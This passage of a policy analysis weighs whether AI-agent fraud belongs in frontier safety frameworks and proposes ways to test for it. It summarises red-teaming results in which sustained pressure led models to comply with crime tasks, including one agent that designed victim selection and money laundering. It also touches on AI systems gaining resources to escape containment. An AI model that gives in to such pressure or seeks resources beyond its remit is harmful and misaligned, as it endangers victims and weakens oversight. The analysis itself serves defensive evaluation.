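Tests of biological risk have similar problems, though, because nobody can observe how a model's score on coaching laboratory work relates to deaths. OpenAI accepts those tests as proxies, and by the same standard, fraud is measurable enough to include.

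### Severe

Unless a single attack becomes enormous, fraud can meet OpenAI's financial threshold only if analysts add up separate thefts. OpenAI's definition doesn't rule this out, and its threshold for cyberattacks already takes account of their total volume. There is also a moral argument for adding up the thefts, which is that a victim who loses a pension is no better off if other victims lost theirs on different days.

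Some writers on AI risk argue more broadly for considering harms that build up. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover by rogue AI, and accumulative ones, such as misuse that gradually erodes economic structures. Both are existential risks under that distinction, so even a large amount of fraud would qualify only if it threatened something like the working of the economy. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a focus on vivid catastrophes can cause people to miss harms from everyday use. It covers conversational AI in general and calls for careful study of cause and effect before concluding that repeated use is harmful.

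Any common harm becomes severe if it is added up over a long enough period, so analysts need to choose a period. One year seems reasonable because most fraud statistics are annual. Over one year, AI would have to increase recorded online fraud many times over to reach OpenAI's threshold.

It is also unclear whether stolen money counts as "economic damage". The money changes hands but isn't destroyed, so an economist might count only the wider costs, such as extra security and lost trust. That would make the threshold even harder to reach. California's law avoids this problem by counting loss of property.

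Fraud might more easily meet OpenAI's alternative measure, the death or grave injury of thousands of people, if that included suicides and serious mental illness after scams. But the known cases of agent-run fraud provide no evidence of such harm on that scale, so ordinary agent-run fraud fails this criterion for now. A false warning that set off a bank run could meet it, but that scenario remains conjecture.

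### Net new

Fraud is an old crime, but it can meet this criterion on scale and cost. One person who holds thousands of patient conversations at once, for a few cents each, is doing something no one could do with the tools of 2021.

On the other hand, scams were a huge industry before AI agents existed. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reports that the company disrupted nearly 12 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year. Some of those scammers probably used AI, so the figure doesn't show what people could do without it. But romance baiting was taking tens of billions of dollars a year before ChatGPT existed.

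It is hard to describe an outcome that is plausible, severe and new in scale. Human scammers have already shown that they can steal $20 billion a year, so losses of that size would not be new. Losses of $200 billion would be new but are much harder to believe. Supporters of inclusion can argue that AI lowers the cost of fraud, but it lowers the cost of nearly all written work, so this matters only if it leads to severe harm.

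Fraud still passes under OpenAI's wording, even though open-weight models can already run scams, because OpenAI compares the outcome with a world without frontier AI. Those existing models do matter when a company judges a particular release. Muse Spark scored only 3.3 points higher than Kimi K2.5, and Meta warns that Kimi's score may be too low because the test cut off half its replies. Many such small increases could still add up to risk creep.

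### Instantaneous or irremediable

The harm to an individual can be irremediable. Many victims never get their money back, and Cavaglieri, in *Scammers are thriving on Meta's social media platforms*, reports for the consumer organisation Which? that many don't qualify for reimbursement. Even a full refund may not repair a marriage or restore someone's health.

But OpenAI applies this criterion to the severe harm, and with ordinary fraud only the total harm is severe. That total grows over months or years, so banks and platforms have time to intervene. Meta says it deals with some catastrophic harms outside its framework because they unfold gradually or can be partly remedied. It still includes scams in the framework, so it presumably thinks they could do enough damage quickly or that people could undo too little of it.

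The answer also depends on what counts as a remedy. If compensation counts, the same scam is more remediable in the UK, which has a refund rule, than in a country without one. Slow, repeated fraud probably fails this criterion on the most natural reading, but a wave of impersonation that emptied accounts in a day could meet it.

### Harassment

| Criterion | Best case that harassment passes | Best case that it fails |
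|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Agents could keep up pressure on thousands of people at once | No documented path leads to OpenAI's level of severe harm |
| Measurable | AgentHarm already tests whether models accept and complete harassment tasks | A completed task doesn't show how much the target would suffer |
| Severe | Serious mental injury to thousands of people could count as grave injury | OpenAI doesn't mention mental injury, and fear and silence have no obvious dollar value |
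| Net new | One operator could do work that now takes a large staff | Governments already run such campaigns with people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Nobody can reliably recall a published address or intimate image, or reverse a suicide | Platforms can remove accounts, and some targets recover their reputations |

There is a stronger case for calling harassment irremediable than fraud, because no payment can undo some of its effects, but the severity test is harder for it to meet. A developer could include harassment by broadening the definition of grave injury or by adding a measure of harm to fundamental rights, but either change would bring many other risks into the framework.

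### The case against inclusion

Critics worry that including fraud would take attention away from catastrophes. OpenAI gives this as the reason for its high threshold. Meta made a similar argument in 2025, saying it wanted to focus on urgent outcomes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". Critics could also argue (this is a reconstruction) that models might exceed a fraud threshold so easily that staff would come to treat all warnings as routine, including those about weapons.

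Fraud isn't a theoretical risk, however, and Meta listed scams in the same document. The Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing resources according to both likelihood and impact, which implies giving at least some to a harm that is almost certain. Much of the work also wouldn't compete for the same specialists, since research on pathogens is unlikely to need an expert on money mules. Competition for the attention of the people who approve releases is harder to avoid.

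Critics can also argue that institutions other than AI developers should deal with fraud. OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and police and platforms have powers that AI developers lack. Meta (2026) describes a joint operation with the FBI, the US Department of Justice, Thai police and others in which it disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres and Thai police made 21 arrests. These figures show that the institutions are active, but they don't measure how much fraud the operation prevented.

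Platforms may also have financial reasons not to act against scams. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* describes internal documents from late 2024 in which Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion, or 10% of its annual revenue. According to one document, users were shown 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. In the article, Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the documents gave a distorted picture. Meta also says that reports about scam ads fell by more than half over 15 months.

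Even if the true revenue is much lower, a company that earns money from scam ads has mixed incentives to remove them. Those incentives undermine the claim that others have the problem under control, but they are a better argument for regulating platforms than for delaying an AI model. Sandeep Abraham, a fraud examiner and former Meta safety investigator, told Reuters that regulators shouldn't let technology companies profit from fraud if they wouldn't let banks do so.

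The most practical objection is that withholding a model is a blunt remedy for a crime that relies on ordinary abilities such as polite, patient conversation. The unnamed safety researcher who defended OpenAI's decision on persuasion made a related point.

However, companies can include a risk without withholding the model. In its 2026 framework, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI says that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing a model's abilities, and it accepts limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard. A developer could leave conversation open to everyone but check the identity of customers who want agents to make thousands of calls or manage hundreds of accounts. Users of an open-weight model can remove such controls, so the objection is much stronger for those models.

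### The case for inclusion

Supporters of inclusion can point to harm that AI is already causing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong and the actual harm from criminal misuse as substantial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists deception and fraud with AI-generated content among existing harms, though it cautions that listing a risk doesn't necessarily mean the risk requires policy action. Neither judgement is specifically about agents, and people still ran most of the known scams.

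Whether a risk is already causing harm also doesn't determine whether it belongs in a frontier framework. OpenAI notes that developers may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened, which is the main reason to assess models for weapons risks before release. Supporters of including fraud might answer that the public will have little confidence in a process that gives more weight to hypothetical victims than to existing ones. That reconstructed argument is about public trust and has no bearing on how severe fraud is.

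A more original argument is that developers could use fraud to test whether their threat models work. Estimates of catastrophic risk rest mostly on expert judgement, but with fraud, a developer could predict how much a new ability would increase a certain type of scam, then compare the prediction with complaints a year later. Repeated errors would be a reason to doubt how the developer turns test scores into forecasts of harm. No company appears to have made this argument for including fraud, so it too is a reconstruction.

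This approach has two problems. Complaints rarely reveal which model a scammer used, so a rise in complaints might have little to do with the new release. And a method that predicts scams well could still fail for biological weapons, which involve different actors and bottlenecks. The exercise would still be worthwhile as research, but a company could do it without making release depend on fraud risk.

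The third reason for inclusion is that an AI system acting on its own could talk people out of their savings and use the money to rent computers or pay people to help it. OpenAI already includes acquiring resources in its research on autonomous replication. Meta lists acquiring money and computing power among the ways an AI system might escape containment, though it says the threat needs more research before it can be tested rigorously. Meta doesn't suggest that such a system would get its money through fraud.

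Critics can reply that this is a reason to test for loss of control, not to add every criminal gang to the threat model. An AI system might also earn money honestly. But one test could provide evidence about both misuse and loss of control, since a simulated victim loses the same amount whether the agent acts for a gang or for itself.

### Why expected loss doesn't settle it

Expected cost is an incomplete guide because very different risks can have the same expected cost. A 1% chance each year of a $500 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $5 billion a year, the same as a risk that costs exactly $5 billion every year. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for pandemics or fraud.

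A single $500 billion shock could bankrupt companies that would have survived a long series of small losses, which might cause further damage beyond the $500 billion. If the catastrophe is a pandemic, the deaths can't be reversed. Some steady losses are irreversible too, but banks, insurers and governments have more chance to spread the financial cost.

People can also learn much more from the steady loss, because defenders would soon see whether it was rising or falling. Over ten years, it would total $50 billion if it stayed constant, about $22 billion if defenders reduced it by 20% each year, and about $130 billion if criminals adapted faster and it grew by 20% each year.

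Defenders would learn very little from ten years without the rare event. The chance of ten such years in a row is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 95% if a safeguard has halved that risk. Defenders would need about 300 years without the event to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1%. They would have to choose safeguards without that feedback, which is a good reason both to work on the rare event before release and to distrust the original estimate. If the true yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the expected cost could be from $500 million to $25 billion a year.

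Experts can at least rate typical and catastrophic harm separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on both. For the harm people suffer when they act on false beliefs, the experts gave an average severity of 3.44 out of 5 and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. That category is much broader than fraud, and the percentages are judgements without a track record.

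A developer also needs to know how much harm its own work would prevent. Cutting the chance of the $500 billion event from 1% to 0.9% would save an average of $500 million a year, as would cutting the steady loss by 10%. But suppose scammers using one company's model cause a fifth of the steady loss, and most would switch to another model if they lost access. Even perfect safeguards at that company would then prevent less than 10% of the loss. The same reasoning applies to weapons if other models are equally capable and poorly protected.

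### Positions between full inclusion and exclusion

Meta comes closest to full inclusion, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to exclusion. A middle option is for a company to put fraud in a lower tier, with duties proportionate to the harm. Google's tracked levels and OpenAI's Research Categories are two ways to do this, though neither company has applied its system to fraud. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* supports this approach in general terms, calling for proportionate safeguards that still let people get useful help from AI.

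Google's system would suit fraud better, because OpenAI still requires a Research Category to have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI also uses this tier for major risks such as nuclear and radiological weapons, which it moved there partly because materials are hard to get and much of the necessary information is classified. OpenAI's version is weak because a company could list fraud, publish an occasional summary and never change a release decision.

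Another option is to include only fully autonomous fraud or attacks that threaten a whole financial system. These cases are the closest to a frontier catastrophe, but this rule would exclude most of the operations that researchers and companies have documented. California's law partly adopts the autonomy condition by covering fraud only when it happens without meaningful human oversight. Meta's original requirement that a model automate the entire scam had a similar problem, which its 2026 version largely fixes.

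Companies could instead monitor fraud, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for emerging risks, and state in advance what would move it into a stricter category. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews each Research Category, and OpenAI could respond to autonomous replication by making it a Tracked Category. OpenAI doesn't give a numerical trigger for that change.

A trigger for fraud might be a confirmed operation in which agents handled every step from first contact to cash-out, or $100 million in thefts by one operator's agents. These are illustrations that no company has proposed. Triggers based on real crimes would be met late, since victims are slow to report and developers see only part of what gangs do. A company could add a trigger based on ability, such as a model reliably opening accounts and moving money past realistic controls in a closed test.

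## What should be tested, and at what cost to work on weapons and cyberattacks?

Most of the fraud-related tests that developers already run measure how persuasive a model is or how often it refuses. A test built on a fraud threat model would measure how much of a gang's work an agent can take over. The automated part would be cheap and needn't take much away from work on weapons and cyberattacks. Studies with volunteers cost more, and senior safety staff's time is harder to find.

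### Tests that ask for money

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from another model, the mark, which has just received $100 and has instructions to be rational about spending it. For the GPT-4.5 system card, the safety document released with the model, OpenAI (2025) ran 1,000 conversations for each model it compared, always with GPT-4o as the mark. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate of any model tested. But the model behind OpenAI's deep research tool collected more money overall, 21% of everything the marks had, because GPT-4.5 tended to ask for only $2 or $3.

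A developer would have to decide which of those results matters more. Frequent small payments resemble the furniture scam, while the total amount taken is a better guide to investment fraud.

MakeMePay also measures ability and willingness together. Sherwood News reported that an earlier model, o1, got money from the mark about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safeguards and about 11% afterwards. The drop presumably reflects lower willingness rather than lower skill, so a model with a low score could still be good at fraud if somebody removed its safeguards.

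Outsiders can still run the test on any company's model using Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's open testing software. Changing how the mark revises its beliefs can reveal different risks in the same models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) repeated MakeMePay with some marks that weighed evidence according to probability theory and others that leaned towards what they wanted to believe.

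In Google DeepMind's Money Talks test, a model tries to persuade study participants to give to charity, and its score is the average amount they agree to donate. *Gemma 2* (2024) includes results from this test and from another in which every model persuaded some participants to take an action it suggested. Google thought the models probably succeeded because people trust what happens in a paid study, which is a problem for any persuasion test with paid participants.

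### What replaced them

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework less than two months after publishing the GPT-4.5 results, so the framework no longer requires tests like MakeMePay. The same revision dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized that change, according to Fortune (2025). The change matters for fraud because extra training can make a model more willing to run scams.

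Google DeepMind has moved to larger studies of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read information cards. They could then back their decision with a commitment in principle and with money. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal. For some participants they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and for others they told it not to deceive.

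The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by subject and country, so a result from conversations about health may be a poor guide to conversations about savings. A fraud test can't just count lies and pressure tactics, because using manipulative techniques more often didn't consistently make the model more successful. Honest persuasion also counted as success in the experiments, so they don't directly measure skill at fraud.

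### Tests of harmful agents

AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of malicious tasks, includes fraud among its categories. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite its finding that GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of harmful tasks without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. The figure covers all of the benchmark's categories, not only fraud, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

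Li and colleagues also ran 12 models through four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered different risks. But a company that chose its fraud benchmark after seeing the results could probably find one that made its model look safe, so it should commit to a benchmark in advance.

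Song and Qi (2026), in *ANCHOR*, come closest to treating fraud as a frontier risk. They built an automated malicious user that keeps pressing an agent to carry out crimes drawn from US court records. When asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every task, GPT-5.2 refused 62% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 5%. Under pressure, these three models and five others eventually complied with all 30 tasks in the longer test.

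Song and Qi then tried two scenarios, a biological weapon and financial fraud run through 1,000 chatbots. They chose both to match Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the fraud scenario, the agent produced a system for choosing victims, managing thousands of conversations and laundering the proceeds.

This is good evidence that an agent's refusal of a single request doesn't show how it will respond to a determined criminal, but much weaker evidence that the fraud would be catastrophic. Another model simulated the agent's tools, and a third judged how much harm the results could do, so the test didn't show whether the system would work against real banks and platforms. The models tested are also older than those on sale now.

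The newest of these results is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested Astra without its outside safeguards on harmful requests adapted from difficult real conversations, and checked both its actions and its final reply. OpenAI gives fraud as one example of the requests that Astra handles more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence of Astra's propensity to help with fraud, but it doesn't show how much Astra could do for a gang if it complied. Meta's five-turn scam test is aimed more at measuring that ability.

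### What a fraud test would measure

Labour is the bottleneck in romance baiting, so a test should measure how much of it the agent replaces. The five measures below are a proposal based on the economics of scams, not an industry standard.

One measure is the cost per successful deception, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of victims who pay. In Squire's experiment, model time cost less than half a cent per payment for DeepSeek, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, and about 13 cents for Opus, which seldom took the money. A realistic test should also include the cost of accounts. If the furniture scammer loses an $85 account after every 100 conversations and 1% of targets pay, each payment costs the scammer $1.50 in model time and $85 in accounts. A test that counted only model time would miss that the scam loses money.

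The number of human hours per hundred victims measures the bottleneck more directly. If a person spends half an hour on each conversation and 1% of targets pay, a hundred victims take 5,000 hours of work. If an agent handles the conversations and a person spends ten minutes with each of the 200 most promising targets, the same hundred victims would take about 33 hours. A test could measure this by having a small team use the agent against simulated victims and recording the time the team spends.

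A developer should also record what share of a scam's stages the agent completes without a person. An agent that finishes four of the five stages scores 80%, but which stage it fails matters a great deal. A gang can easily hire someone to take photographs, but if the agent can't receive money, it still depends on the gang's mule accounts. The developer should publish the result for each stage as well as the total.

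Persistence matters because romance baiting takes weeks. The test would check whether the agent still has a consistent identity and story after 7, 14 and 28 days, and whether it can recover when it forgets something or loses an account. Developers can speed this up with simulated victims that reply without breaks. That would test the agent's memory, but not whether a platform would have noticed the account during the weeks a real scam takes.

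Finally, the test should score what happens to the victim's money, as Squire recommends, not whether the model refuses. Running each scenario twice, once with the fraud disguised and once with it stated plainly, would help separate models that fail to notice a scam, which need better judgement, from models that notice and continue, which need a stronger tendency to stop. When Squire's models played the seller, the buyer paid in 48% of conversations where the model had recognized the scam and in 85% of those where its readable reasoning showed no sign of recognizing it.

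All five measures need a comparison with freely available models. If a new model cuts the work from 5,000 hours to 33, but a free open-weight model already cuts it to 40, withholding the new one would achieve very little.

### Testing without real victims

No ethics board should approve an experiment that defrauds strangers, because they couldn't consent and might suffer badly even if the researchers repaid them. Akbulut and colleagues also say that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. Their participants knew they were in a study, and afterwards had to watch a video explaining it and pass a comprehension quiz.

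Consenting volunteers can still provide useful evidence if they aren't told every detail, as in the WhatsApp trial. But showing that a new model gets money from 15% of participants when an old one gets it from 10% would take nearly 700 people per model by the usual statistical standards. A month-long test on that scale would be slow and expensive.

Simulated victims cost almost nothing by comparison. Running and grading Squire's experiment cost less than $34, not counting her time. Akbulut and colleagues warn that such tests are only as good as the simulation. A developer could check the simulation by occasionally giving volunteers and simulated victims the same low-stakes scenario. If both groups rank the models in the same order, the simulation is probably good enough for comparing new models, even if its payment rates are wrong.

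Evaluators can use closed copies of real systems to test the stages of a scam that involve no persuasion, which conversation tests leave out. An agent could try to open accounts at an imitation bank, or to keep its profiles from being removed from an imitation social network that uses real moderation rules. These tests harm nobody, but banks and platforms would have to help build them and may not want to reveal how their controls work.

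### Measures after release

Once a model is in use, the developer can count scams and banned accounts, but either number can rise because crime has increased or because detection has improved. A more informative measure is how many people a scam network contacted before the developer banned it. If that number falls from 25,000 to 2,000, detection has improved in a way that matters to potential victims, even if the number of bans has doubled.

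Banks can provide the missing information about losses. A developer could send a bank the payment accounts it found while investigating banned users, and the bank could return the total those accounts received, without customers' names. If 50 banned networks had taken $30 million, an average of $600,000 each, the developer could estimate how much a faster ban would save. Privacy law would limit what the companies could share, and some networks would have used accounts the developer never found.

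These figures are most useful if the developer decides in advance which ones would trigger a deeper assessment. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already contains much of the necessary procedure. OpenAI collects reports of possible incidents from automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press. When it accepts a model's remaining risk, it also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for doing so. Such conditions could include a confirmed scam in which an agent did everything up to cash-out, or a tenfold drop in human hours per hundred victims in a closed test.

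Somebody has to watch for the condition, and somebody has to act on it by a deadline. For example, the investigations team might report a qualifying case within a week. The testing team would have a month after that to repeat the fraud tests with more realistic tools and experienced investigators. Senior staff would then decide whether to add safeguards or move fraud into a stricter category.

The threshold for a closer look should be fairly low, because a false alarm wastes only a few weeks of work. A company should demand much stronger evidence before restricting a model, since restrictions affect every honest user. It shouldn't wait for official loss figures, which arrive late.

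### Which test is worth more?

Suppose a developer has to choose between a fraud test and a biological one. A simple estimate of what each is worth is

value of a test = *H* × *a* × *d*

where *H* is the expected harm per year, *a* is the share of that harm the developer could avert, and *d* is the chance that the result changes a decision. The inputs in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

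| Case | Yearly harm | Share the developer could avert | Chance of changing a decision | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $5 billion | 5% | 20% | $50 million |
| Biological attack | $5 billion | 30% | 10% | $150 million |
| Fraud, with more control over the harm | $5 billion | 20% | 20% | $200 million |
| Fraud, with no decision attached to the test | $5 billion | 5% | 0% | $0 |
| Biological attack, low estimate of harm | $0.5 billion | 30% | 10% | $15 million |
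| Biological attack, high estimate of harm | $25 billion | 30% | 10% | $750 million |

The harm in the first two rows is the same size, but the biological test is worth three times as much as the fraud test because the developer can avert a larger share of the harm. Scammers who lose access to one model can often switch to another, whereas few models may be able to help with a weapon. The two tests would be worth the same if the developer could avert 15% of the fraud instead of 5%, and the fraud test would be worth more at 20%. In this formula, the share of harm the developer can avert matters as much as the size of the harm, although people arguing about fraud usually focus on size.

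Developers can also increase their control over fraud. Reporting scammers' payment accounts to banks might stop thefts that a refusal would only push to another model. If several companies acted together, scammers would have fewer alternatives, at least until open-weight models caught up.

Biological tests may be less likely to change a decision because companies already take precautions. OpenAI says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Once strong safeguards are in place, another worrying result may change little. Fraud has fewer safeguards, so a bad result could lead to new ones. But if a company has no fraud threshold and no plan to change its monitoring, the test has no value under this formula, however large the harm. OpenAI's manipulation category still has no tiers, so the value of a fraud test there would have to come mostly from improving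 monitoring.

The last two rows show that the ranking is very uncertain. Across a plausible range of biological risk, the biological test could be worth anywhere from much less than the fraud test to 15 times as much. A company that gives extra weight to deaths or irreversible harm would rank the biological test higher. OpenAI reasons similarly within its weapons category, where it prioritizes biological evaluations because the potential harm is more severe.

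The developer also has to consider how much one more test would add, rather than the average value of its tests. If it already runs 20 biological tests, a 21st is probably much less likely to change anything, while a first fraud test might reveal something new.

### Do the tests compete?

If a fraud test cost $500,000 and a biological study cost $5 million (again, invented figures), both would prevent far more harm than they cost, and a developer with enough money should run both. But the developer would pay for them while the savings went mainly to victims and banks, so it might still test too little without pressure from regulators.

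Competition between tests is a bigger problem when they need things that money can't quickly buy. Fraud and biological tests mostly need different specialists, but fraud and cyber tests share more of them because cyber teams already test social engineering. All of these tests also need engineers who can set up agents, get the best performance out of them and check the results, and a company may have only a few who do this well.

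Some existing tests of whether models can operate independently could also provide evidence about fraud. In 2025, OpenAI's autonomy research included testing GPT-4.5 on simple software tasks related to fraud and acquiring resources. A test in which an agent opens accounts and receives money could likewise provide evidence about both fraud and an AI system's ability to support itself.

Monitoring is harder to share. OpenAI now checks all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers for signs of misbehavior by the model, which takes significant computing power. Adding a check for fraud would probably take fewer resources than building a new system. But the existing system looks for models that depart from what they should be doing, whereas an agent running a scam may be following its user's instructions perfectly.

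Time before a release is often the scarcest resource. METR had only seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5, too little for any test that follows a conversation for weeks. Automated tests fit this schedule much better, and OpenAI ran them throughout GPT-4.5's training and again on the final version. A developer could run simulated scams in the same way, then do the slow studies with volunteers on a model that is already public. Senior staff would need to discuss fraud only if the automated results changed sharply.

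If the same engineers run both fraud and biological tests and have time for only one more before release, they should usually run the biological test. A company that finds a fraud problem a month after release can still add checks and ban accounts before most of the year's harm has happened. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer has to run both tests before release.
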